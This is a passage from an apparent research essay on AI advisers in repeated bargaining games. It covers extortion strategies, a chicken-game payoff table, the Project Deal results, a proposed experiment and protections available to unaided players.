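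Other bargaining experiments suggest that an agent can also demand too much. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, agents based on GPT-4o and purpose-built statistical agents. The statistical agents captured the most surplus, and the GPT-4o agents did about as well as people. According to the paper, conceding too readily invites exploitation, while demanding too much risks rejection. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a negotiation competition between AI agents. Warm agents reached more agreements and left their opponents more satisfied, but earned less than dominant ones.

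### When both sides have advisers

If Y also has an adviser, it will detect X's strategy and look for ways to get her to change it. The outcome then depends on who can commit to a strategy. The table shows the long-run averages, X's first, when a player who can commit plays extortion with χ = 3 and a player who can't responds as profitably as possible.

| | Y can't commit | Y commits to extortion |
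|---|---|---|
| **X can't commit** | open to negotiation, for example 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **X commits to extortion** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of the game of chicken. Each player wants to be the only one to commit, and both do worst if they both commit. So if two loyal advisers each recommend committing quickly, their users could end up worse off than two people without advice who cooperate out of habit. The advisers might avoid this by arranging something like Press's treaty, or by recommending strategies that reward only fair cooperation, but both sides being well informed isn't enough to bring about either.

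The user of the better adviser may also gain without any commitment. In Project Deal, Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of this gap may come from differences in the items sold, because an Opus buyer saved only an estimated $2.45 on the same item. A weak adviser may therefore leave Y at a disadvantage that he doesn't notice.

### The missing experiment

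No published experiment appears to have had an AI adviser recommend extortion to a person playing against someone without an adviser. Separate studies have found that programs can steer people's choices, that language models can reason about an opponent and the length of a game, and that some people prefer selfish representatives. It is still an inference that a loyal adviser would recommend extortion, that its user would stick to it, and that an opponent without an adviser would give in.

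Some existing studies come close to testing this situation. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with an AI that gave advice, commented on their ideas or acted for them. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs AI agents that maximise expected payoff with simulated people who learn and who value gains and losses as psychologists think people do. But simulated people will refuse an unfair deal only if the researchers program them to.

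A direct test would put pairs of people in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma and give an adviser to neither, one or both. Each adviser would be told only to maximise its user's total payoff. Researchers could record what the adviser recommended, how often the user followed the advice, and how the other person responded. Only some pairs would know who had an adviser. To separate bad advice from weak commitment, some users would have to hand the game over to a program they couldn't change.

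### What could protect the unaided person

Telling Y that X has an AI adviser might make him look more carefully at his share. But if he learned that X was following a program she couldn't change, he would have less reason to refuse, and a committed extortioner would want him to know that. He would benefit more from knowing whether X can change her strategy and what he would earn from a fair partner.

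A public record of X's behaviour could make extortion less profitable, because people who saw how she treated Y could avoid her. But it has a similar drawback, since it could also help her extort. In D'Arcangelo and colleagues' trust game, people extorted successfully only when partners could see their whole record, because it showed that the extorters kept to their terms. Reputation protects Y best if future partners can refuse to deal with X.

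Y's freedom to leave is probably a stronger protection, as long as he can find a fairer partner. If only X can replace her partner, Y is worse off, as in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment with replaceable partners.

An adviser of his own could tell Y how unequal the deal was. If X was still learning, the adviser could recommend an unbending strategy that lowers her payoff when she is greedy. If she couldn't change her rule, even a perfect adviser could only tell him to cooperate or find another partner.
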